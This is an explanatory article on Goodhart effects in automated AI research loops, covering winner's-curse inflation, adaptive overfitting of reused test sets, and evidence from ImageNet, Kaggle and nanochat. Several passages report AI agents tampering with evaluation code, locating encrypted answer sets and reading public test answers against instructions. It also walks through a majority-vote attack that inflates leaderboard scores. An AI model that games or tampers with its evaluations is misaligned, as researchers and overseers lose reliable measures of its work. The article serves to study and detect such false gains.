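# Goodhart effects in automated AI research that optimizes benchmarks and loss

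## Automated research loops and the scores they optimize

In an automated research loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to a piece of code, runs an experiment, and keeps or drops the change based on the resulting score. The agent is usually a large language model that can edit files and run programs. Researchers use these loops to train models faster, raise benchmark results and speed up software. AI laboratories now publish estimates of how much of their research is done by AI systems.

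An automated research loop is meant to find a better training method or a more capable model. Judging either directly is slow and expensive, so the loop optimizes a proxy score that a computer can produce in minutes. A Goodhart effect occurs when the proxy score stops reflecting the real goal because a person or program is optimizing it. The problem is much older than AI, but a loop can run hundreds of trials in a day or two, and each trial is another chance for the score to rise for reasons unrelated to the goal.

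### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*, an automated research loop of a few hundred lines of code (Karpathy, 2026). *autoresearch* divides the work among three files. The first, prepare.py, downloads the data and evaluates the model, and nobody is supposed to change it. The second, train.py, contains the model and the whole training procedure, and the agent may rewrite anything in it. The human writes only the third, program.md, a page of plain-text instructions to the agent.

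A cycle begins when the agent picks an idea, such as a smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights), and edits train.py. It then starts a training run, which always stops after five minutes. The evaluation code measures how badly the new model predicts text it did not train on. If the error is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edited file as the starting point for the next cycle. Otherwise, it reverts the file. Keeping a candidate edit is called a promotion, and a promotion is false when the candidate is actually no better.

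Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The fixed time limit makes the experiments comparable, since a larger model helps only if it scores better in the same five minutes. The results also depend on the machine, because a faster computer gets through more training in that time, and a different design may work best on it.

Karpathy's description includes no minimum margin and no repeat runs, so any lower number counts as an improvement. OpenAI set a stricter rule for a contest to train models that fit into 16 megabytes. According to a copy of the rules on Mintlify, a documentation host, a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error). Entrants must also supply enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's reason is that results vary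 between runs.

### Data, loss, benchmarks and leaderboards

Machine-learning researchers train a model on training data, use validation data to choose between methods and settings, and keep test data for a final check after those choices. This separation guards against two problems. A model can memorize its training examples, and a researcher who picks the best of many methods by their validation scores has fitted the choice to the validation examples, even though no model trained on them. A held-out set consists of test examples that neither training nor the search has used. The cycle that Karpathy describes uses only training and validation data, so any check on held-out data has to happen outside it.

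Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. For each token (a word or a fragment of one) the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Autoresearch reports the loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here B is the length of the text in bytes, and the sum runs over all its tokens. A token adds almost nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability near 1, and adds more the lower that probability was. Dividing by B makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens of different sizes. A model that scores 0.72 could in principle compress the text to about 9% of its original size, since a raw byte takes eight bits.

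A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic method of grading, and a leaderboard ranks entries by one number under common rules. Karpathy (2025) maintains a leaderboard for *nanochat*, his code for training small language models, a simplified version of which is used in autoresearch. It ranks entries by "time to GPT-2", the time that eight Nvidia H100 processors need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, an average of 22 evaluations. Another leaderboard, the NanoGPT speedrun, ranks entries by the time they take to reach a target validation loss. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records there between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, and four are credited jointly to a human and an AI agent.

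These scores take little work to compute because people did most of the work once, in advance. Training loss is a by-product of training. A program can reuse the same validation and test sets for every candidate, and computing the loss on them takes no human judge. A benchmark comes with its answer key, and a leaderboard place takes only a comparison of two numbers. By contrast, finding out whether an idea would improve a laboratory's next large model can take a large training run. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, the journalist Kahn (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy such as training a smaller network.

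### What the agent found

Karpathy ran the loop on nanochat for two days, during which the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the agent's finds included a normalization step that lacked a scaling factor, a group of weights that had no regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme values), and several optimizer settings that were off. Karpathy had missed these problems when he tuned the code by hand.

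The agent searched on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and the time to GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Schmid reports that all the improvements carried over. Karpathy added on Hacker News that a later round had cut the time to 1.65 hours. For that round he told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code, and some of the changes that helped were new pieces of model architecture.

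This is better evidence than the loop's own score. The larger model was twice as deep, and its target was set by benchmarks instead of validation loss, so luck on one validation file is unlikely to explain the gain. The evidence is still limited, and Schmid cautions that the run was not a controlled study. The 11% gain also comes from all the changes together, so it doesn't show that each one helped. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own automated speedruns, removed kept changes one at a time to see which still mattered. Dropping the harmful ones improved its record by about 20 training steps.

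CORE is also an imperfect measure. Between the first two nanochat records, validation loss improved from 0.74833 to 0.74504 bits per byte, while CORE fell from 0.2585 to 0.2578. The drop in CORE is small, the second model was deeper, and a copy of the leaderboard's instructions on Mintlify includes a warning that CORE can be noisy. Still, the two metrics need not move together, and a loop that uses only one of them won't detect a change in the other.

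### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That slogan does not explain why the measure fails. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four mechanisms.

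- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy also picks favourable noise. The best of a hundred training runs by validation loss usually owes part of its lead to a lucky random seed.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and parts from it at extreme values. Tuning a chatbot a little against an automated predictor of human ratings tends to improve it, while very heavy tuning can push it towards odd text that the predictor rates highly and people do not.
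- Causal: proxy and goal rise together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy directly achieves nothing. If better models happen to write longer answers, training a model for length will give long answers and not necessarily good ones.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims knows what the proxy is and games it. A developer who knows which benchmark customers consult can train a model on that benchmark's questions.

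The regressional effect is easy to calculate if the true gains of candidate changes and the errors in measuring them are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances V and E. A candidate's expected true gain is then its measured gain multiplied by V/(V + E). If V and E are equal, half of any measured improvement is, on average, noise. This happens even when the agent is careful and does not cheat.

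### Four ways for a gain to be false

A measured gain in a research loop can be misleading because it came from luck on a reused test, a shortcut, or tampering, or because it is real but does not transfer.

The loop scores many candidates on the same examples and keeps the winners, so some changes survive by luck. Over many rounds, the surviving changes come to fit the quirks of those examples, which is called adaptive overfitting. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) isolates this effect with a task whose labels are independent coin flips. No method can legitimately beat 50% accuracy on this task, so any score consistently above that comes from fitting the public labels, and the advantage vanishes on a held-out set.

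A shortcut raises the score through a quirk of the data or task, without changing the scorer. In another task by Prasad and colleagues, the agent must predict a value for records from various sources, such as users or devices. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, and each has its own fixed offset that cannot be inferred from the rest of the record. An agent can score very well on the public test by averaging each source's earlier values. The held-out set contains only new sources, which have no earlier values to average.

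Tampering means changing the scorer, the timer or the reported result, or reading the answers. An agent that edits the evaluation code to return a lower loss has tampered, even if its model is also slightly better. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier cases in which frontier models altered evaluation software and located encrypted answer sets. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure, which includes both shortcuts and tampering.

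Even when the measurement is correct, a change may help on the small model and the given data but have no effect or do harm elsewhere. A gain transfers if it reappears on other data, on larger models or in real work. In nanochat, for example, Karpathy had tuned the batch size on a 12-layer model, where half a million tokens was a sound choice. At 26 layers, one million worked better, and switching to it cut the training time by about 5%.

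Each of these failures needs its own check. Testing on new examples from the same source detects gains that came from luck, but it misses a shortcut if the new examples share the quirk that the shortcut exploits. Rerunning the submitted code with a scorer the agent could not modify and answers it could not read detects tampering. A gain that does not transfer will pass all of these tests, and only a larger run or actual use will reveal it.

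### What automation changes

Human researchers commit all of these errors. On Hacker News, a reader asked Karpathy whether his loop had found broadly useful ideas or "industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset and hardware. Another replied that this is basically what machine-learning researchers do anyway. The reply has some merit, but automation changes the conditions in at least three ways.

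Automation greatly increases the number of trials. If 700 useless changes each had a 1% chance of looking better by luck, a loop would promote about seven of them. Outsiders may never learn how many trials a result took. METR warns that the speedrun's public list includes only the ideas that worked, and that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the four records that credit an agent.

People also read less of each trial. In an article for the technical publisher O'Reilly, a user of autoresearch described leaving the loop running overnight. Of its 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9%. But a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, was changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent checked its recorded edits rather than the file that ran, so it kept testing ideas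 with a setting it had not chosen. The user opened the logs only after the scores stopped improving, having lost about four hours of computing. Nothing in the scores had looked wrong, and the same inattention would let a false gain go unnoticed.

Finally, a language-model agent can read the evaluation code and work out what would raise the score. Older automated tuning methods, known as AutoML, mostly try random or evolutionary variations and use only the resulting score. They can still find flaws by chance. Another Hacker News reader recalled an experiment in which an algorithm designed a circuit that exploited defects in one chip and failed on a second chip of the same model. In autoresearch, the evaluation code sits in the same folder as the file the agent edits. Karpathy marks it "do not modify" and, in the same instructions, advises users to disable all permissions when they launch the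 agent. Prasad and colleagues made their evaluator read-only but left the public test answers where agents could find them, and told the agents to use those answers only through the evaluator. On the coin-flip task, the agents frequently read the answers anyway and used them to compare candidate models.

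## How choosing by a reused test set inflates scores

Luck alone can inflate the score of a model chosen for scoring well. A test set has a limited number of items, so a model's score differs somewhat from its true accuracy, the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of similar items. For one model tested once, chance is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But a loop that keeps the highest-scoring models favors those whose scores were raised by chance, which is the regressional effect.

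*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of false promotion. First, a loop may pick the best of several candidates within a round, and that candidate's lead is partly luck. Second, the loop makes many decisions over many rounds, and each one could be wrong. Third, the candidates come to depend on the test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. The first two would cause false promotions even if every round used new test items, and standard statistical corrections can handle both. The third arises only when the loop reuses its test set, and those corrections do not cover it.

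### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose a loop tries 150 methods that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 2,000 items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points.

Most of the 150 scores will fall between 78% and 82%, and the loop keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is on average about 2.65 standard errors, or 2.4 points, above the mean. The loop would report about 82.4% for a method that will score 80% on new items.

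The same calculation for other sizes gives the expected inflation of the best score, in points:

| Equally good candidates | 200 items | 2,000 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

With 2,000 test items, going from 150 candidates to 1,000 adds only half a point to the inflation, while cutting the test set to 200 items triples it. A common approximation puts the expected maximum of K draws at √(2 ln K) standard errors, but this is too high for small K. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

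Real candidates are neither equally good nor independent, and both facts shrink the inflation. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, four versions at a time, and tests each against the incumbent, the version currently in use. In their model, on a fresh set of items, the best-looking candidate's gain is overstated on average by

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four draws, 2.65 for 150), e is the part of the standard error specific to each candidate, and s is the spread of the candidates' true gains. When s = 0, the formula reduces to κ × e, as in the 150-method example. If the true gains vary as much as the errors do (s = e), the 2.4 points in that example fall to 1.7.

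Only candidate-specific error matters here, because error that all the candidates share does not affect which one wins. For example, if the answer key is wrong on one question, every good method loses the same point. In Hu and Tang's runs, candidate-specific error made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a measured gain. Even so, with 16 test items, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

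Choosing which changes to accept can increase the overstatement again. If a change lowers accuracy by one point and the measurement has a standard error of one point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases chance error outweighs the harm, and the measured effect exceeds the true effect by 1.5 points on average. A loop that accepts such a change records an average gain of about half a point when accuracy has fallen by one point.

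### Testing over many rounds

Suppose an agent proposes a change of exactly that harmful kind in each of 100 rounds, and the loop draws new test items every time. The loop will accept about 16 of the changes. The gains it logs will add up to roughly 8 points, while true accuracy falls by 16. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this for proposals that are all equally harmful: accuracy falls at a steady rate while every accepted change is recorded as a gain. Accuracy falls faster with more candidates per round and slower with more test items.

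The assumption that every proposal is harmful is extreme, but less so than it sounds. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and rewrites lowered the score on average. An agent that has already found the easy improvements will mostly test changes that do nothing or make things worse.

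A loop can accept useless changes even if it requires statistical significance in each round. If each round has a 5% chance of accepting one, the loop has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 rounds and more than a 99% chance in 100. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. A loop that plans 200 rounds of eight candidates would have to require p < 0.00003 for each candidate, and would reject many real improvements that are too small to meet that standard.

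A loop that reuses its test items and compares every candidate with the best score so far is partly protected against useless candidates, because they set new records less and less often. Among equally good candidates with independent errors, each is equally likely to have the top score, so the tenth score has a one-in-ten chance of setting a record and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. Records become rarer because later candidates have to beat a best score that already includes some luck. Over 700 useless candidates following a baseline, the expected number of records is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about six.

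Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. With 16 reused items, promotions over an incumbent that had won an earlier round overstated the gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicted for fresh items. Lock-in may also let a worse incumbent with good luck beat a better candidate with average luck. Hu and Tang did not isolate that effect, and in the one setting where they drew new items every round, the final gain was no higher.

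### Candidates fixed in advance and candidates that adapt

The worst-case error from reusing a test set depends on whether the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score.

Suppose someone writes down k candidates in advance and tests all of them on n items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the error for each one: the probability that a score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this result in their analysis of competition leaderboards. Setting the total equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

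ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of their true accuracies, where ε is of order √(ln k / n). For the 150 methods on 2,000 items, with δ = 5%, ε is 4.7 points. This is larger than the 2.4 points calculated earlier because it is a guarantee for all the scores at once, at any level of accuracy, while the earlier figure is an average for the best score. Testing 15,000 methods instead of 150 raises ε only to 5.8 points, because ε depends on the logarithm of k.

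Hoeffding's inequality applies directly only to a candidate chosen without reference to the test items. In an automated research loop, the agent reads each candidate's score before it designs the next, so every candidate after the first may already reflect chance features of the test set.

A counting argument still gives a guarantee. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right, so after one score the agent may continue in any of n + 1 ways. After k scores there are at most (n + 1)^k possible histories. If the agent's next step is a fixed function of what it has seen, the candidates these histories lead to form a list that does not depend on which items are in the test set. The bound for fixed candidates therefore holds for everything on the list, with (n + 1)^k in place of k. But the logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k × ln(n + 1), so the bound now contains k itself rather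 than its logarithm.

For 150 adaptively chosen candidates on 2,000 items, this calculation allows an error of up to 53 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Sharper proofs remove the factor ln(n + 1). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) puts the error from adaptive choice at order √(k/n), and an explicit strategy reaches that order when each item has two possible answers.

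Keeping every error below 5 points with 95% probability requires about 2,120 test items for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, and about 2,580 for 10,000. When each choice can depend on earlier scores, and every submission gets a score, ten times as many candidates require about ten times as many items.

### The majority-vote construction

Blum and Hardt describe a simple method, which they call the boosting attack, that produces an error of order √(k/n) using only the scores. In the version below, the test has n = 10,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the submitter knows nothing about the questions.

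1. Fill in k answer sheets at random. Each sheet has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score on this test will typically miss 50% by about half a point.
2. Submit all the sheets and read their scores. The average distance from 50%, up or down, is 1/√(2πn), or 0.4 points.
3. Flip every answer on each sheet that scored below half. A sheet with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%, and the flip needs no further submission. The sheets now average 50.4% on this test.
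4. For each question, give the answer that most of the sheets give, and submit the result.

The derivation takes a few lines. After the flips, each sheet is right on any given question with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). The sheets are independent of one another, so the number of right votes on a question has mean k/2 + k/√(2πn) and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if this number is above k/2. The mean exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), and dividing that by the standard deviation gives √(2k/(πn)). The expected score of the final sheet is therefore

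Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With 400 submissions, the average question gets 201.6 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 10. That is only 1.6 votes more than half, but the lead exists on every question, so the final sheet scores about 56%. With 10,000 submissions, it scores about 79%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the procedure has only extracted information about this answer key.

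Picking the best single sheet inflates the score much less than combining sheets does. The best of 400 random sheets would score about 51.5%, and the best of 10,000 about 51.9%. The gain from picking grows with the square root of the logarithm of k, the number of sheets. Combining the sheets according to their scores makes the final candidate depend on all k results. When k is small compared with n, the number of test questions, the gain from combining is close to 0.32 × √(k/n), which is the same order as the adaptive bound.

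The original version by Blum and Hardt discards the sheets with below-average scores instead of flipping them, which leaves half as many sheets to vote, so 400 submissions yield about 54.5%. They simulated it with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 for a mock leaderboard. The leaderboard score was strongly biased, while the final submission stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores gives little protection, because their theorem still holds if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

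Feldman and colleagues note that the construction is adaptive only in its last step, because the earlier submissions are independent of each other and only the final one uses their scores. Someone who tested 400 ideas in parallel, without looking at any result until the end, could therefore still inflate the score by combining the ideas based on their scores. The combination rule is close to boosting and other ordinary ways of merging models. An agent that weighted its past models by their validation scores would be doing something similar without intending to cheat.

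### Why hiding the test set is not enough

The construction works even if its author never sees a test question. A submission can be a program that derives an arbitrary but repeatable answer from the text of each question, for instance by converting the letters into a number and checking whether it is odd. The evaluator runs 400 such programs on the private questions and returns 400 scores. The final program computes all 400 answers to each question, flips those from the low-scoring programs, and takes the majority vote. It will score about 56% on 10,000 private questions.

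Keeping a test set secret prevents an agent from reading the answers or training on the test items, which is a separate problem from choosing by test scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, make the same distinction and test it on recorded results from four benchmarks for language models. They submitted random routers, programs that send each question to one of two models, and then built a final router by majority vote. The scores came from one part of each benchmark, and the rest was held out.

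One version of their simulated leaderboard revealed only new record averages. Even then, the gap between the leaderboard's best score and the held-out result, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 4.1 points at the 90th percentile of trials. In 49% of trials, the attacker's router ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

Benchmarks with several tasks often publish a score for each. In a second version, the leaderboard also revealed the task scores of any router that no earlier submission matched or beat on every task. The gap rose to 8.4 points, and the false-winner rate to 95%. With more tasks, a submission has more ways to beat earlier ones on at least one task, so the leaderboard reveals the scores of more submissions. Allouah and Duchi used up to 32,768 submissions designed to mislead, and they leave open how often ordinary development would run into this weakness.

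### What the worst case assumes

The √(k/n) bound assumes that the analyst, human or machine, uses the feedback in the most damaging way possible, and that the evaluator returns a score for every submission. People rarely use feedback that way, and studies that rebuilt well-known test sets have found much less overfitting than the worst case would allow. Most research loops do return every score, but this is a design choice. Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule releases a score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

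Part of the reason is that an analyst can do better than random guessing on real test items. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of items that are hard to classify. If a model already answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions reliably and has narrowed the other 2,000 to two equally likely answers, the construction applies only to those 2,000. After 400 submissions it would get about 64% of them right instead of 50%. This adds 2.8 points to the total score, less than half of the 6.3 points it would gain if it were guessing between two answers on all 10,000.

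The attack is also harder when each item has more possible answers. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images and 1,000 categories. The best attack on it by Feldman and colleagues overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 submissions, even though it started from a good model's predictions. By comparison, the majority vote would gain about 10 points on 50,000 two-way questions. Feldman and colleagues think the kind of attack that works on ImageNet is unlikely to happen by accident.

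Another explanation is that most research ends in one of a small number of familiar recipes, far fewer than the (n + 1)^k histories that the counting argument treats as if each could end in a different candidate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) counts possible descriptions instead of histories. If the test set influences the final method only through a short message, the error depends on how many different messages were possible.

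They tested this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. One agent searched for good training methods on a validation set, and another compressed the findings into a few words of technical shorthand. A new agent then received only this message and the training data. In eight tasks, messages of 32 tokens were enough to largely reproduce the original results. One language-model recipe with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but lost quality at eight. The new agent had no access to the validation set, so it could not have matched the result if the gain had come from quirks of that set.

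The formal bound is loose. With 5,000 validation items, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and messages of 16 tokens, it allows an error of 14 points, and it applies to the reproduced model, not the original. The experiment is stronger evidence than the bound. Bertran and colleagues also checked that the test could fail. When they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the short message.

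Sun and colleagues estimated how often a working loop makes false promotions. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest land, and the loop kept the best change that improved the score on 2,000 reused items. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 promotions were false when judged on 50,000 separate examples. Even so, the final programs were truly about 7 points better than the starting one, and the reused items overstated their improvement by only 0.4 points.

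In the same experiment, a Bonferroni rule that corrects for picking and repetition but ignores the dependence on earlier results made no false promotions among more than 200. This suggests that adaptive choice added little inflation here. One likely reason is that the proposing model got its feedback from a separate development set, so the reused items could do little to shape its proposals. Because the rule was strict, it improved true accuracy by only 2.4 points with 2,000 items, compared with 7.0 for the loop that simply kept the best candidate. With 10,000 items, the difference nearly vanished.

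Much smaller test sets lead to much larger errors. Hu and Tang preregistered their main study and ran small Qwen models, made by Alibaba, on three kinds of task: sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems. When the loop made its choices using the same 16 items each time, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better results on question sorting, where the smaller of the two models gained 24 points in held-out accuracy instead of 14. On the mathematics problems, no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points in held-out accuracy, whatever its own score.

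## How far reused test sets have misled researchers so far

Machine-learning researchers have chosen models on the same public test sets for years, which in the worst case can make the scores meaningless. Several teams have checked how much this inflated scores and found that the effect was usually small. Most of their evidence comes from human researchers using large test sets, so it may not apply to AI agents.

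### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on two image-recognition benchmarks: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew 2,000 pictures from the collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of ImageNet's photographs, and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. Then they tested a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

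Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues equated the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress.

Chance could not explain drops of that size, because 10,000 images pin down a model's accuracy to within about a point. That left two explanations. Years of tuning might have fitted the models to the old images, or the new images might simply be harder (a distribution shift). To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came after more tuning on the old test set, so overfitting should have inflated their old scores the most, and their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on new images. Instead it grew. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

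new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. A model that scored 80% on the old images instead of 70% would be 11 points ahead on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, and on both benchmarks the order of the models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test set can become harder by accident. They recorded how often crowd workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the set that matched the original's picking rates, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the set of photographs that workers picked most often, it was 2.1 points higher. This one data-cleaning choice changed accuracy by about as much as the whole spread among the convolutional networks developed in the years after AlexNet.

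The experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the line would look the same in that case. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that testing for it would probably require new examples drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has for years split each competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit predictions for both parts without knowing which items belong to which, and they see only their public score until the deadline. The private score decides the winner. When the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a systematic gap between the two scores points to overfitting.

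*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and its public test set had about 249,000 items. With that many submissions, the majority-vote construction could raise the public score of random guessing from 50% to about 62% on a test of that size with two possible answers per item. In the actual competition, public and private scores were almost equal.

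Across the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five had larger gaps. One had a nonrandom split, one had only 90 public test items, and another drew its roughly 4,000 test items from just seven people. The other two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, too few to measure accuracy well.

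Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting would matter most. In two of the four biggest accuracy competitions, the scores still matched closely. In the third, the public score was about a point too high, and in the fourth it was about a point too low. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions, but with test sets this big, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that mild overfitting may have occurred but did not change which entries were among the best. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

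### Why people overfitted so little

Reusing test sets has misled researchers less than it could have, partly because competing models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors.

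Luck causes smaller differences between test scores when models get mostly the same images right. Suppose two equally accurate models are tested on the same 10,000 images. If exactly one of them is right on 38% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.62 points. If exactly one is right on only 15%, the standard error is 0.39 points. Testing a new model that resembles the old ones therefore adds much less chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculate that similarity among ImageNet models lets researchers safely test about four times as many models, provided the models are fixed in advance. They also found high similarity among the models produced by two automated searches on CIFAR-10, one over training settings and one over network designs.

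The large number of categories also reduces overfitting to the test set, as Feldman and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet showed. A third explanation is that researchers follow something like Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule without meaning to. If they react only to clear improvements, very little information about the test set reaches their next design. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects.

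The short-message experiment by Bertran and colleagues belongs to the same family of explanations and resembles a 2021 proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. Arora and Zhang estimate overfitting by imagining a referee who knows the field only as it stood when the benchmark appeared. The less a researcher would have to tell this referee to describe the winning model, the less the model can have overfit the test set.

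### Tuning directly on the test set

Those studies inferred overfitting from published models and old competitions. In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert produced overfitting deliberately in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Choosing them by test score breaks a standard textbook rule, but the paper lists widely used code that does it, including the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library.

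In each run, they trained 30 copies of a model with randomly drawn settings, then compared the test scores of the copy that did best on validation and the copy that did best on the test set. Any difference was the advantage of having seen the test results. They did this 30 times, with new random splits of the data, for eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 36,000 trained models. The table gives the results for three of the benchmarks, with ranges across the eight designs.

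| Benchmark | Gain from choosing by test score (points) | Normal variation between runs (standard deviation, points) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 41% |
| MRPC (detecting paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 13% |

Choosing settings by test score instead of validation score gave an advantage on every benchmark, but usually one smaller than the variation between runs. Often there was nothing to gain, because the same settings scored best on both validation and test data. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal neighbours swapped places. Raising the number of settings from 30 to 100 in one follow-up made no real difference. On the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the settings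 chosen by test score and those chosen by validation score did about equally well, which suggests that the small CIFAR-10 gain was luck.

The rankings held because every design was tuned the same way. On the paraphrase task, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both models were tuned on validation data, and by 87.2% to 87.1% when both were tuned on test data. But RoBERTa tuned on test data would beat DeBERTa tuned on validation data by 0.9 percentage points. A research loop can easily make this unfair comparison if it tries dozens of variants of its own idea on the test items and compares the best one with a baseline tried only once. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2010 warning by Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot that overfitting a noisy selection score can matter as much as the difference between learning algorithms.

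Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, because it ignores earlier scores when it picks the next settings. Their result covers one honest search at a time, and they did not measure the cumulative effect of many groups reusing the same data.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Visitors keep writing new requests, so the test items are not fixed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from two million comparisons and argued that companies could nevertheless inflate their scores by choosing which results to publish. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

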